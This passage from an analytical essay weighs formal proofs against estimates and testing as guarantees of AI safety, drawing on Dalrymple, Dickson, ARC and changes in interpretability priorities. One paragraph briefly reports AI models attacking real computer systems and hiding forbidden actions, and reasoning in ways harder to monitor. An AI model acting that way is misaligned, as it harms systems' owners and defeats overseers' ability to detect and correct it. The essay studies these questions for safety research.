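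Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This history supports understanding a system instead of only testing it, but it is a weak argument for proofs, because bridge engineers rely on estimates with safety margins.

### A strict proof of the wrong statement

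The Max-of-4 theorem is easy to state because everyone agrees what the largest of four numbers is. For most systems, somebody has to define failure and describe how outputs affect the world. If they get either wrong, a valid proof shows that the network meets their specification, but not that it is safe.

The central objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs about software don't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to check that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

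Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and the body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, because a machine can compare a sequence with a list of known pathogens without simulating anybody. But that guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen, which is the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

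Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system that is provably safe according to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is about 99% when ε is one in 100,000, but only 37% when ε is one in 1,000. No proof about the network can justify the value of ε, so someone still has to justify it another way.

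Nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, so one proposal is to list many things people might do and require the system to be safe whichever of them happens. This is again a worst-case guarantee, but over people's actions instead of the network's weights. If the list is broad enough to plausibly cover what people do, few useful systems may meet the requirement.

They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require a world predictable enough to model, in which case the verifier could model it too. But the AI needs just one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out all of them, which takes a much better model.

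Their most convincing reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that safety arguments depend on such assumptions, but concludes that if the hard part is showing that the model matches reality, it would be better to work on that directly, by listing the possible threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

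The objection that a specification may be wrong applies to weaker guarantees as well, so it is no reason to prefer an estimate to a proof. ARC's method for estimating the risk of a disaster, for example, needs a detector that decides which outputs are catastrophic, and the detector can be wrong. Random testing has a slight advantage because people can judge each answer without a formal definition.

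The specification may miss some danger, which is a reason not to spend much effort removing the last small chance of error from the check that a model meets it. If there is a 1% chance of such a gap, a randomised check that errs once in a million raises the total chance of a mistake from 1% to at most 1.0001%, so requiring a check that never errs would gain almost nothing. This argument doesn't justify relying on a heuristic estimate, whose own chance of error could be far larger than 1%.

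Dickson also points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof describes the system that is answering. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this because they can show that an answer came from a particular network, but they are slow for large models. For a physical machine, somebody would still have to inspect the hardware.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over much of the specialist work of writing proofs. This is now happening in mathematics, where AI systems prove hard theorems and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check.

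Automation should help with proofs about networks, which people have so far written by hand. Gross told Filan that he first limits the proof's length, for instance by requiring that it grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. He then looks for the division of inputs into cases that captures the most of the network's behaviour within that limit. An AI system could try thousands of such divisions, and a proof checker would reject any invalid argument.

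Making proofs easier to find doesn't make a given proof quicker to check. If the leftover terms in a network have no pattern that would allow a short proof, a better prover won't find one. A developer also can't switch to another problem, as mathematicians can, because it needs a proof about the particular network it wants to release.

Better provers could still provide evidence about who is right. Gross and colleagues could not find a short way to bound the Max-of-4 model's copying table. If an AI system found one, ARC's pessimism would look less justified, at least for small models. Repeated failure by very capable provers would support ARC's pessimism, though a proof might exist that they had all missed.

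Researchers must still decide what to prove. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with theorem proving, but saw much less evidence that it would help with specifications and models of the world. A proof assistant can check whether an argument is valid, but not whether a definition of harm leaves something out.

### Fewer researchers seeking complete explanations

Short proofs like the Max-of-4 ones also depend on explanations, and two of the teams best placed to find those explanations have changed direction. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of networks' mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering,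 which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call a pivot to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A partial explanation of a large network may give no bound at all, because a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. A monitor that recognises a few signs of trouble inside a model may still be useful even if the rest of the model is not understood.

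But the change is weak evidence that complete explanations are impossible. Lindsey writes that they have been difficult to achieve, and also gives reasons related to urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so they are harder to monitor by reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to investigate why. A team could make the same choice even if it believed a complete explanation was possible in ten years.

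The change doesn't vindicate ARC either, because ARC's estimates also require someone to find the structure in a trained network. ARC hopes to run an automatic search for that structure alongside training, which would rely less on people studying finished models, but the search has not yet worked on an ordinary trained network of any size.

Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

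If Cammarata is right, explanations for large models will be much easier to find, and proofs will have a better starting point. The proofs will still need to bound everything the explanations leave out. A neuron can have a clear function and also respond weakly to thousands of other things. A researcher describing the neuron can reasonably ignore those weak responses, but a proof has to add them up.
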